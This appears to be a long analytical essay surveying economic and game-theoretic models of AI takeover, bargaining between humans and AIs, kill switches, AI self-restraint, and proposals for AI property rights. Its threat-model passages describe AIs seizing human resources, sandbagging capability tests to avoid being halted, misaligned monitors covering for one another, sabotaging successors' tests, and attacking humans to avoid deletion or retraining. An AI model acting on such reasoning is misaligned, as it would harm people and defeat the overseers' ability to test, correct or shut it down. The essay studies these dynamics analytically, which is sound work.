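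Trammell and Ho deal with enforcement more directly. They compare ways for a state to distribute money by how much control each gives people over the capital behind it, leaving aside how the state would raise the money. With a basic income, Marta receives cash, and her only control over the companies is her vote for the politicians who regulate and tax them. A sovereign wealth fund, such as Alaska's, owns shares on behalf of all citizens, so it can vote at company meetings and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Under "universal basic capital", Marta holds the shares herself, perhaps with limits on selling them. She no longer needs the legislature to approve each payment, but she still needs a court to make the company pay.

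Their most extreme option adds a kill switch that lets each owner shut down or destroy a particular piece of equipment. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very dangerous if badly designed. They include it because it would let people withhold machines, much as workers withhold labour in a strike.

A switch would change Marta's disagreement point. Suppose a machine in her name earns 50,000 euros a year and the AI company that runs it stops paying her. Without a court or a switch, the company keeps the 50,000 and has no reason to negotiate. With a switch, she can cut the machine's earnings to zero, and splitting the 50,000 evenly gives her 25,000. Her threat is believable because she already gets nothing from the machine.

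The switch would have to keep working for decades on equipment that AIs maintain and replace. If the company secretly disconnected it, or installed a new machine without one, Marta would find out only when she pressed it.

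## Thompson's model of AIs that compete for what humans produce

The economist Henry Thompson argues that people's ability to withhold what they produce could restrain even AIs that give human welfare no weight and are far stronger than any government. In his model, an AI needs zinc that humans own, and it can either trade for the zinc or steal it. He works through four settings, each meant to leave humans in a weaker position than the one before.

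### A government that can punish theft

In the first setting, the simple case described earlier, the AI buys the zinc if humans would lose less by punishing a theft than by leaving it unpunished. The punishment might be a fine, a cap on the AI's electricity or the loss of a bond it posted as security for good behaviour. When the threat works, humans get the market price for their zinc, and no outcome in the model is better for them.

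They would still tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because catching every criminal would cost too much. An AI that understood this could take many things that are each too small to be worth pursuing. Thompson also counts pollution as taking, since it lowers the value of what people own and the polluter pays them nothing.

### Rival AIs to which humans can move

In the second setting, the AI can evade or undo any punishment and has equally strong rivals. Each AI controls its own area, where no other AI can steal. The game repeats every period. Besides trading or taking everything, the AI can skim, which means taking part of the zinc but leaving people enough that they stay. If it ever takes everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's area, where they lose less.

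Three amounts matter to the AI: its gain from taking everything in one period (S), its gain per period from skimming (T), and what it gets per period after people have left (s). Its patience, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a unit one period from now compared with a unit today. Skimming for ever is worth T / (1 − d). Taking everything brings in S at once and s in every later period, which is worth S + ds / (1 − d). Skimming is at least as good when

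d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims when its patience, d, is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. When d is 0.9, skimming is worth 400 to the AI and taking everything is worth only 190, so it skims. When d is 0.5, skimming is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110, so the AI takes everything and people lose it all.

The AI never trades in this setting because it gains more by skimming than by buying. Even in the good outcome, humans hand over 40 units every period and get nothing in return. They keep the rest because the AI gains by leaving it with them. They have no right they could enforce against the AI.

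Thompson treats the amount the AI takes as fixed, but people's ability to leave would limit it. Suppose people produce 100 units a period, a rival AI would take 30, and moving would lose them the equivalent of another 10 a period. They would lose 40 in total by leaving, so the local AI could take up to 40 before they left. If moving lost them 45, it could take up to 75. Rivals that wanted more people could attract them by taking less, and the local AI would have to take less too. The option to leave protects people best when they lose little by moving and several AIs want what they produce.

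### One AI with a lasting interest in human output

In the third setting people can't leave, perhaps because one AI is much stronger than its rivals or because the AIs have agreed not to compete. Thompson takes his answer from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson wondered why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily all the time, to bandits such as White Wolf, who robbed them and moved on.

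Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more over the years by taking only part of what people make, because the people then have a reason to keep working. He will also pay for order and public works that raise their output. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and calls this stake in the whole territory an "encompassing interest".

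An AI that rules alone faces the same choice under the same condition as in the previous setting. Here, the payoff after taking everything, s, is low because people who have lost everything see little point in making more zinc.

A patient AI would therefore tax people, but Olson expects such a ruler to choose the rate that brings in the most revenue. Suppose people would produce 100 units without any tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by one unit. A 20 per cent tax collects 16 units, a 50 per cent tax 25, and an 80 per cent tax 16. The AI would choose 50 per cent, and people would keep 25 units. It would also build a road or a clinic if each unit it spent raised human output by at least two, since it receives half of any increase.

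This protects people who produce things. Marta is retired, so an AI that cares only about output would lose nothing directly by taking her house. It might leave her alone so that younger people keep working and saving for their own old age, but it could also take property only from people who have stopped working. Thompson says that slavery fits the same logic. A patient owner would feed, educate and provide medical care to the people it owned as far as this increased what it could extract from them.

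Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they don't age and can keep backups. A patient AI might commit to a fixed tax schedule so that people invest more. He warns against a safety proposal to build AIs that care only about the near future, because a powerful AI of that kind would gain more by taking everything at once.

Olson is less confident about such promises, because no judge can enforce them against an absolute ruler. He notes that kings and dictators have often confiscated property or repudiated their debts when they had reason to think only of the short term. An AI could be in the same position if a rival might replace it. Suppose its patience would be 0.95 under secure rule, but it has a 30 per cent chance of losing its territory each period. Its effective patience is then 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, which is just below the threshold in the example, so it takes everything. Rivalry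 can therefore lead a ruler to take more from its people, even though it also gives them the option of moving to another ruler.

*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also objects to Olson's account, because he treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, unlike Stalin or Mao. A paperclip maximiser would presumably be closer to Olson's ruler than either of them, as long as it needed human output to make paperclips. The same blog later welcomed Thompson's paper as a serious model of a danger that, according to the blog, people worried about AI had failed to model properly.

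### An AI that must pay before the goods exist

In Thompson's last setting, the AI can take from people only once, so it gains nothing by leaving them an incentive to work. He thinks this could happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same human zinc. Olson's roving bandits are in the same situation, which could easily arise among many AIs unless they divided people up between them.

People move first this time. If they produce a large stock of zinc, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, there is little to steal, and the AI can ignore them or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. Suppose zinc delivered today is worth 50 to the AI, and the best use of its time elsewhere is worth 40. The AI will pay in advance if it values later delivery at least 80 per cent as much as immediate delivery. People then deliver the promised zinc, because otherwise the AI would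 take what little they have.

Thompson bases this model on Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century that draws on the reports of about 20 European travellers. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland for ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could often overpower the villagers, who could not run away. Leeson argues that villagers made trade possible partly by having caravans pay first and wait for the goods. A caravan that had paid for goods not yet made had more to gain from collecting them than from raiding the village.

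| Setting | When the AI holds back | What it then does | How humans fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government can punish | Punishing costs humans less than the theft | Trades | They get the market price |
| Humans can move to rivals | It is patient enough | Skims | They lose part of their output every period |
| No exit | It is patient enough | Taxes | They lose part of their output every period |
| One chance to take | It is patient enough to wait for delivery | Pays in advance | They get the market price |

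Thompson's payoffs don't fully support his claim that human welfare worsens from one setting to the next. When the AI pays in advance, humans receive their highest payoff, the same as under an effective government. They are worse off only if the AI is too impatient and ignores them, which leaves them at subsistence.

The result may also be too optimistic, because the model leaves out some things a much stronger AI could do. It could collect the zinc and then take back its payment, unless people had already eaten or used it. It could also threaten to hurt people unless they produced more, which would make withholding work a weak defence.

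### Could people really leave?

In the worked example, taking everything reduces the AI's later income from 100 to 10. For income to fall that far, nine tenths of what the AI could take must move away or stop being produced. People could move their skills, their savings and some machines, but not a zinc mine, a farm or Marta's house. An AI that competed for mobile people might therefore tax wages lightly and land heavily. Marta could escape the land tax by leaving, but she would lose the house she was trying to keep.

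Leeson notes that refusing to deal with a violent party works when the weaker side can move and the stronger one can't, but not when only the stronger side can move. Software can move much more easily than people. In Thompson's model, though, a rival defends the next area, so a local AI can't follow people who leave. If the rivals' borders were weak, people would gain little by moving.

Rivals might also agree not to compete for people. Suppose two AIs each take 40 per period from their own populations. Either could take less for a while, attract people from the other and earn 70 once, after which competition would leave both with 10 per period. Keeping the agreement is better if

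40 / (1 − d) ≥ 70 + 10d / (1 − d),

which holds when d is at least 0.5. An AI patient enough not to take everything, with d above 0.67, is therefore also patient enough to keep the agreement. With ten AIs, one that broke the agreement could attract people from nine others. If that earned it 300 once, the agreement would need a patience of about 0.9, so a larger number of rivals offers people some protection. AIs that could read each other's programs might manage without any patience at all.

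Such an agreement would move people from the second setting to the third. This would not necessarily lead to confiscation, because a patient AI in the third setting wants people to keep producing and so still taxes them instead.

### Would AIs still want what people make?

An AI could also take the mine and run it with its own machines. Thompson does not work through this case, but the model can represent it by changing only the value of s. The table keeps S at 100 and T at 40, so skimming is always worth 400 at a patience of 0.9.

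| Income per period after taking everything (s) | Patience needed for restraint | Value of taking everything at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 190 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 370 |
| 39 | 0.98 | 451 |
| 50 | No level is enough | 550 |

When s is 50, taking everything gives the AI more in the first period and in every later one, so a more patient AI has even more reason to do it. More generally, restraint is never better for the AI once it can earn at least as much from seized land and equipment as it could by taking a share of what people produce with them.

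This undermines Thompson's main conclusion, that humans lose everything only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail together. Here people can leave, but the AI still seizes the mine, however patient it is. People who leave keep what they can carry, until their new ruler can replace them too. Withholding future work doesn't help either, because the ore is already in the ground.

Thompson expects lasting demand for human work because of comparative advantage, the principle that a producer who is better at everything still gains by leaving some tasks to others. Suppose an AI could use an hour of computing to produce either 10 units of zinc or engineering designs worth 100 units. It would give up designs worth 10 units for each unit of zinc it made, so it would leave zinc to people, even if a person made only one unit an hour.

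But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people's work is worth more than the resources they use. If the AI could collect 5 units a year from a miner but earn 8 by covering the land that feeds and houses him with solar panels, it would do better to take the land. The mine might also need only simple machines that use very little computing. According to Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's summary of the economist Pascual Restrepo's work (*Discussion*, 2025), AI that can do what people do could let the economy grow through more computing, without depending on human labour. Competition among AIs for people would not solve this, because Mohseni proves in a different model that what people can gain from it falls to zero once AIs need nothing from them.

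Henry Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might pollute heavily, in which case people could pay it to stop. This may be right for an AI that needs neither human work nor anything people own. But an AI that doesn't need human miners may still want the mine, and it could simply seize whatever people offered to pay it.

### Gans's argument that an AI may limit itself

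If people can no longer protect themselves by leaving or withholding their work, they need AIs to remain weak enough for a government to punish. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans gives a reason why even a paperclip maximiser might remain that weak.

Thompson starts with an economic model of a "jungle", in which agents differ in strength and the stronger can take everything from the weaker. A newly built paperclip AI has no strength and must use resources to gain it. If each increase in strength let the AI seize more resources than it used to gain that increase, it would keep getting stronger until it owned everything.

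Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To become powerful, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a second AI whose goal is to acquire power. The second AI would be stronger than the first and would want its resources as well as everyone else's. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it leaves the second AI off. It is willing to switch on a research AI that looks for better ways to make paperclips, because it can withhold resources from an AI that has no power. Without power, these AIs can obtain resources only through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that they would leave people no worse off.

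One way around this is to give the second AI the goal of handing its gains to the paperclip AI. Gans replies that the second AI could never be certain it had finished, so it might expect to need more power later and keep resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. His argument fails if an AI could instead improve itself directly while keeping its original goals, a possibility he leaves open. A shorter version, *AI and the paperclip problem* (Gans, 2018), adds that a person could build an AI whose goal is power.

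The argument also requires the paperclip AI to be almost certain it would lose control. Suppose it can make 100 paperclips a day alone and 1,000 a day with a power-seeking assistant that obeys it, but none if the assistant rebels. If it cares only about the average number of paperclips, it will use the assistant when the chance of obedience is above 10 per cent. Henry Thompson avoids the question by assuming his AI is strong enough to control any AI it delegates to.

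Self-restraint is less reliable when there are many AIs. An AI that leaves its power-seeking assistant off may lose its resources to a rival that switched one on, so caution no longer guarantees that it can keep making paperclips. An AI that expects this has much less to lose by taking the risk of switching on its own assistant.

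## Mohseni's model of bargaining between humans and AIs

If AIs become too strong for any government to punish, how much humans keep depends largely on what the AIs still need from them. Mohseni models this as a bargain over resources. Many people hope that humans and AIs will stay useful to each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for humans whatever the AIs care about. Mohseni asks when such a mutualism (biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners) could last.

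### Share, capability, independence and care

In the model, humans and AIs divide one unit of resources, which stands for all land, energy and materials. The human share is the fraction humans get. An AI's capability is how much of its goal, such as paperclips, it can produce from one unit of resources. Its independence is the fraction of that output it could still produce without human cooperation, so an AI with an independence of 0.7 would lose 30 per cent of its output if people stopped helping. People can help only if their share is large enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Care is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare instead of its own goal. The indifferent AIs discussed so far have a care of 0.

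Human welfare in the model is

1 − e^(−s × human share),

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, s is 10 and humans reach 0.63 again with a tenth of all resources. Mohseni compares every outcome with this former level. He doesn't claim that it is a fair standard, and someone who thinks humans deserve half of everything would object to many outcomes that meet it.

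### Why a voluntary deal can leave humans worse off

Bargaining guarantees humans only their disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal, and this can be less than they had before AI. They could therefore gain from a deal and still end up worse off than before, as Marta did when she sold the strip of her garden.

Suppose humans would lose half their former welfare if talks failed. They would accept anything above about 4 per cent of resources, although they need 10 per cent to live as well as before. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer only enough to keep them working. If that takes 5 per cent, human welfare falls to 0.39, about 62 per cent of its former level. This can happen even if the AI depends completely on humans, because it gives them only what keeps them working, which may be much less than their help is worth.

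Bargaining power in the model includes patience, speed and the ability to make binding commitments. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. With an indifferent AI, 62 per cent of them allowed a division that left both sides better off than they would be without each other. The two sides agreed on such a division in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose to sample, so they are not probabilities.

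### How much an indifferent AI would pay for help

An AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only to get their cooperation. Cooperation can restore humans to their former level and still benefit the AI only if

independence < 1 − share that humans need.

With a needed share of 0.1, the limit is 0.9. For example, an AI with a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.7 could produce 70 alone. If it left humans a tenth of the resources and got their full help, it would produce 90, so both sides could gain. With an independence of 0.95, it could produce 95 alone, so it would lose by accepting the same deal and would give humans at most 5 per cent of resources. If human labour and infrastructure needed a fifth of resources to keep going, the limit would be 0.8.

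This condition does not include the AI's capability. If the first AI became a hundred times as capable, it could produce 7,000 alone and 9,000 with human help, and would gain from the deal in the same proportion as before. A superhuman AI that needs human power engineers might therefore be a better partner than a mediocre one that needs nobody. Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will also be more independent, which seems likely if robots take over the supply chain for computing. He allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing, in which case AIs could continue to depend on humans.

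Humans also have leverage if they can damage an AI's output when talks fail. Suppose they could destroy 150 units of output belonging to a fully independent AI. At a capability of 1,000, this would be 15 per cent of what the AI could produce, so it would rather leave humans a tenth of the resources than fight. At a capability of 10,000, the same damage would be 1.5 per cent, and the AI would rather accept it than give up a tenth.

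The power to do damage therefore has to grow as fast as AI output. The kill switches that Trammell and Ho discuss might meet this requirement if every new machine had one that kept working. But an AI held back this way would do better if humans did not exist, so Mohseni doesn't count the relationship as a mutualism.

### Competition on both sides

Thompson's argument that people could move to a rival AI depends on rivals wanting what people produce. In Mohseni's model, two or more AIs bid for humans as partners. Each would raise its offer until winning was no better than losing, which happens when the human share equals 1 minus the AI's independence. Rivals with an independence of 0.7 would bid the human share up to 30 per cent. At 0.95 they would stop at 5 per cent, however many there were. Rivals that are copies of one model might not bid against each other.

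Humans may also have to compete with each other. For example, two countries might each be able to supply all the technicians an AI needs. If one asks for enough to restore its former living standard, the other gains by asking for slightly less. They undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement point. This happens even if the AI could produce nothing without technicians, because it doesn't need any particular country's technicians. The countries could avoid this by bargaining as one, much as workers do through a union.

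Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something scarce that the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 per cent of the population controls such an input, for instance the supply of chips. This elite remains better off than before without any care from the AI until independence reaches 0.92. The rest of the population needs the AI's care to be 0.81 even when independence is only 0.5. Average human welfare could look fine while most people were worse off than before. The gap between the two groups depends on Mohseni's assumption that ordinary people have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When he gives them the same position as the elite, they also need no care at an independence of 0.5.

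### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and humans can't impose costs on it, only care can keep them at their former level. At a capability of 100, leaving humans a tenth of all resources costs the AI 10 units of output and raises human welfare from 0 to 0.63. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

care × 0.63 > (1 − care) × 10,

which requires a care of about 0.94. The table gives this lower bound for three levels of capability. In the last column, human productivity rises with capability from 10 to 100 and then 1,000.

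| Capability | Care needed if human productivity stays at 10 | Care needed if human productivity rises equally fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

An AI with all the bargaining power would need to care somewhat more, about 0.96 at a capability of 100, because it stops giving once additional resources are worth more to its own goal. The exact numbers also depend on how one compares a paperclip with a unit of human welfare, which the model does not determine, so Mohseni makes claims only about the trend.

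The rise towards 1 depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. As capability grows, an extra unit of resources must become increasingly valuable to the AI relative to its value to humans at their former level. A paperclip maximiser satisfies this if the same land yields ever more paperclips while people need as much land as before. In the last column, people's need for land falls at the same rate as the AI's output per unit of land rises, so the AI gives up the same output for them and needs to care about them only as much as before.

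The premise also fails if the AI wants only a fixed number of paperclips. In Mohseni's sample, 42 per cent of the combinations required a care of 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, compared with none when the value did not grow.

Training might produce an AI that cares about a measure that only partly tracks human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. Suppose half of that measure tracks real welfare and the other half never changes. A care level of 0.95 for the measure then has the same effect as a care level of about 0.90 for people themselves, which is too low at a capability of 100.

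People may also want to be able to correct an AI, and even an AI with modest goals could resist this. It might be willing to feed everyone, as Barnett expects of an AI with little reason to harm harmless people, but still not let them change its goal. In an extension of the model, the care needed depends on how much people value control and how likely they are to use it. In one example, control makes up a quarter of people's welfare and the AI's goal is fully met. If people would correct the AI half the time, its care must be at least 0.67. If they would always correct it, its care must be at least 0.8. Better oversight therefore requires an AI that is more willing to accept it, though the care needed doesn't rise with capability.

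### Stopping while humans still have leverage

Humans could refuse to build more independent AIs while they still can. In a two-period version of the model, they halt development if they expect a worse deal later than they have now. The halt may hurt both sides, because a more productive economy could have made both better off. The AI would like to promise humans a good share later, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is stronger.

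A little care for people can make this problem worse. In a computed example, halts that hurt both sides occur in 65 per cent of possible later situations if the AI doesn't care about people, and in 86 per cent if its care is 0.8. The caring AI treats people so well in the first period that they have more to lose by continuing. Such halts disappear only when care rises above about 0.995. A commitment that still binds the AI later would also solve the problem. Mohseni thinks humans should build one early, since the two sides also bargain over its terms.

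People also need to know when to stop. If they halt any AI that tests show to be highly capable, a highly capable AI has reason to do badly on the tests. Suppose it values continuing at 100 and the tests catch 30 per cent of the AIs that hide their ability. It will hide its ability if the disadvantages of hiding amount to less than 70 for it. An AI that cares about humans may also hide its ability, because it expects to help them if they let it continue, so hiding is not evidence of bad intentions. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are fairly rare. If they were common, people would no longer let an AI continue just because it had done badly.

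### Selection among AIs

Even AIs that care enough at first might not stay that way. Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant that gives humans a tenth of its resources keeps nine tenths, while a misaligned one keeps everything unless somebody penalises it. The misaligned variant spreads unless its expected penalty (the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of its resources it then loses) is at least a tenth. A 20 per cent chance of losing half its resources is just enough.

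If the monitors are themselves AIs, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread, because they don't report each other. Suppose the expected penalty is 0.5 when every monitor is honest. When 70 per cent of AIs are misaligned, only 30 per cent of monitors still do their job and the penalty is 0.15, so misaligned variants decline. At 85 per cent it is 0.075, and they take over. The tipping point lies at

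1 − 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.8,

or 80 per cent misaligned.

This apparently comfortable margin shrinks quickly if AIs get better at avoiding detection. With an expected penalty of 0.12, the tipping point is about 17 per cent. The margin also shrinks if caring AIs are more generous. If they left humans 40 per cent instead of 10, the original penalty of 0.5 would give a tipping point of 20 per cent.

Companies already leave most monitoring to AIs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues also describe another way for misalignment to spread, even if no variant owns resources. A misaligned AI that helps train its successor could pass on its goals or sabotage the tests that would reveal them.

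Several AIs that all care about humans can still give them too little, because care becomes a public good. Each AI wants humans to do well but would prefer another AI to provide for them. Suppose two AIs each have half of all output, and capability and human productivity are both 10. The first AI has a care of 0.9 and the second 0.7. The first gives humans about 22 per cent of all output, and the second gives nothing because humans are already well provided for, so it grows faster. Eventually the first can't supply 22 per cent even if it gives away everything it earns, and the second starts to help only when the human share falls below about 8.5 per cent. Humans need 10 per cent to keep their former level, so they end up below it. One generous AI among many is therefore not enough unless the others also care enough.

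In a simulation where AI goes from dependent to independent, average human welfare falls below its former level three quarters of the way through if the mix of AIs stays fixed, and less than a third of the way through if selection is fast.

Selection matters more when the AIs that care about humans give them a larger share of their resources. If misaligned variants start at 1 per cent of the population and face no penalty, they reach half of it after about 46 periods when the others give humans a tenth of their resources, and after about 4,600 periods when the others give a thousandth. Today's AI models spread because developers train them and customers pay for them, rather than by keeping resources, which resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than natural selection. Mohseni counts a developer's retirement of a misbehaving model as a penalty. His result applies more directly to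 AIs that own businesses and reinvest the profits.

### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid work even if AI did every task better. Computing would go to its most valuable uses and people would do other work, as with the AI that leaves zinc to human miners. Smith thinks cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for computing.

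The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Computing power is such a limit because human brains don't run on chips, but energy isn't, since people need it too. Smith accepts that if energy were all it took to produce more computing power, starving people to build more AI could be profitable. He doubts it is this simple, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have barely changed, which suggests that something else limits the supply of chips. When he republished the essay two years later, he presented it as a case for some limit on the land and energy that data centres can use.

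Comparative advantage also doesn't determine what people earn. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the market wage for much human labour could fall below what people need to live.

In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means that humans add something to an AI's output, so the AI's independence is below 1. If humans add 3 per cent, the AI will give them at most 3 per cent of resources, but they need 10 per cent. If humans can replace each other, they will get less than 3 per cent.

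### Horses and mitochondria

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles arrived. Smith says they lost the competition for city land and for the human time it took to look after them, but didn't run short of food, which became cheaper.

Some very unequal partners in nature do stay together. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last for one of two reasons. Sometimes the stronger partner still needs the weaker one. When that need ends, the weaker partner can vanish, as happened in *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their work. In other cases, the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction.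 Most mitochondrial genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, and farmers decide which animals breed. Humans might survive under similar control by AIs, but people who hope for a lasting partnership with AI want to avoid that.

### Cheap humans, distant AIs and binding law

Keeping everyone comfortable might take only a tiny fraction of a rich AI economy's resources, which would let exchange work at higher levels of AI independence. If resources became a thousand times as productive in human hands, humans would need only 0.1 per cent of them, and exchange could work up to an independence of 0.999, provided that human labour and infrastructure could run on so little. But technology can reduce the food and energy people need only up to a point, and a fully independent and indifferent AI would gain nothing by giving up even 0.1 per cent of its resources.

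An AI that doesn't need humans might also leave them alone, and Mohseni agrees that they would then keep what they had before. Humans end up worse off only if the AI wants something they use. Outbidding them for land and energy is enough to harm them, even without an attack.

The objection from institutions is harder to answer. If AI remains a tool, everyone else bargains with the people who control it and depends on how much those people care about them. If AIs act for themselves, as in Hanson's scenario where humans live on their savings, somebody has to enforce the law that protects those savings. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would be either another AI, whose care for humans then matters, or a constraint built into the AI, which he regards as a kind of alignment.

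This gives too little attention to Hanson's main point, that AIs might enforce the law against each other for their own sake. In Mohseni's terms, other AIs would then impose a loss on a robber. Unlike the damage humans can do, this loss could grow with AI capability. If other AIs always made a robber lose 15 per cent of its output, for instance by refusing to trade with it, even a fully independent AI would do better to leave humans the tenth they need. Most of Mohseni's results treat all AIs as one party, so they don't show whether other AIs would punish a robber. That depends on whether AIs would see a robbery of humans as a threat to themselves.

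### How much AI depends on humans in 2026

AIs now do much of the work of building AIs. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code the company adds to its software. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, agents worked 5.7 days for every day of human work by November, up from OpenAI's figure of 3.1 in mid-August.

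Hours worked are a poor measure of what agents can finish alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes their performance as uneven. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), their estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over. Agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models.

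People still supply most of the ideas and make the big decisions. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of them said they developed ideas for its November successor in conversation with an AI. Pistillo and colleagues write that people also decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. But people may add less than it seems. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of the time people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

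Mohseni defines independence as what AIs could still produce if people stopped cooperating altogether, which none of these figures measures. Without people, the supply of new chips would stop. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan, and that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of the specialised processors that run AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains that the chip factories rely on foreign equipment and materials, including lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, so no company or country is fully self-sufficient. A new chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

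AI also needs power stations and grids that people build and maintain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 AI processors draws 130 to 180 megawatts. The International AI Safety Report projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4,000 to 16,000 megawatts, enough to power millions of American homes. AIs therefore depend for electricity on workers who also need it at home.

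AIs' independence from people is probably still very low, even though AIs write most of the code at one leading company. Existing data centres might run for a while without people, but AIs could not replace worn-out chips or repair the grid. In Mohseni's model, this puts humanity as a whole in a strong bargaining position for now, but individuals' positions differ greatly. Taiwan's chip engineers could halt most of the world's supply of advanced chips if they acted together. Marta has no work to withhold, so she would need a government that controls something scarce to bargain for her.

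## Proposals to let AIs own property

Several writers think human property would be safer if AIs owned property too, because AIs would then have something to lose. A government could make this possible by giving AIs the right to keep what they earn, which they now lack.

### The law in 2026

An AI agent can negotiate to buy land, but it can't become the owner. The land registry would record the person or company it acts for. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law, AI systems have no rights or duties of their own and belong to their makers, like other software. The owner may copy, alter or delete an AI. If an AI made a deal for itself, the other side could refuse to pay and the AI could not sue. Salib, a law professor, adds in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP that even the coins in an AI's digital wallet would legally belong to the AI's owner.

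Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes that deny AI legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from holding title to property. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a company without human members could substitute for legal personhood. The founder would write an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and would then leave the company. The company would own the property, and the program would control the company. Many states dissolve a company that stays without members, so it is uncertain whether this would work for long.

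### Why each side would attack

An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The owner therefore wants to retrain the first AI or switch it off, and either would stop it from achieving its goals. If the AI resists, the police and the government will side with the owner, so it has to expect a conflict with humans in general. That conflict would endanger everyone, although the benefit of switching the AI off goes to its owner.

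Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including deletion or retraining. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier one between two AIs that could raid each other. Attacking gets the AIs 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to switch them off.

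The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. It requires that an attacker can win a lot and that attacking is safer than waiting to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might have a different structure, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They apply it only to AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a war. Humans can switch off weaker AIs.

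### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

Suppose the law forbade people to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but still let its owner decide what it works on. Under this law, Salib and Goldstein put the payoffs at 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans if the AIs obey and humans exploit them. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. So the two sides stay at peace, but only because humans have in effect transferred 1,500 to the AIs.

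The transfer must be more than 1,000, or the AIs will fight. It must also be less than 2,000, or humans will do better by leaving the AIs alone. If an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the upper limit falls to 999 and no transfer works. Humans could also end this peace by ceasing to exploit the AIs and leaving them alone, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking.

The AIs also have reason to doubt that humans will keep the promise, because keeping it costs humans money every year. If humans expect AIs to become stronger, they may prefer to attack while they can still win. The same doubts would apply to a promise by AIs to leave Marta unharmed. Keeping it would mean giving up whatever they could have made from her land, and the promise itself would give them no reason to do that.

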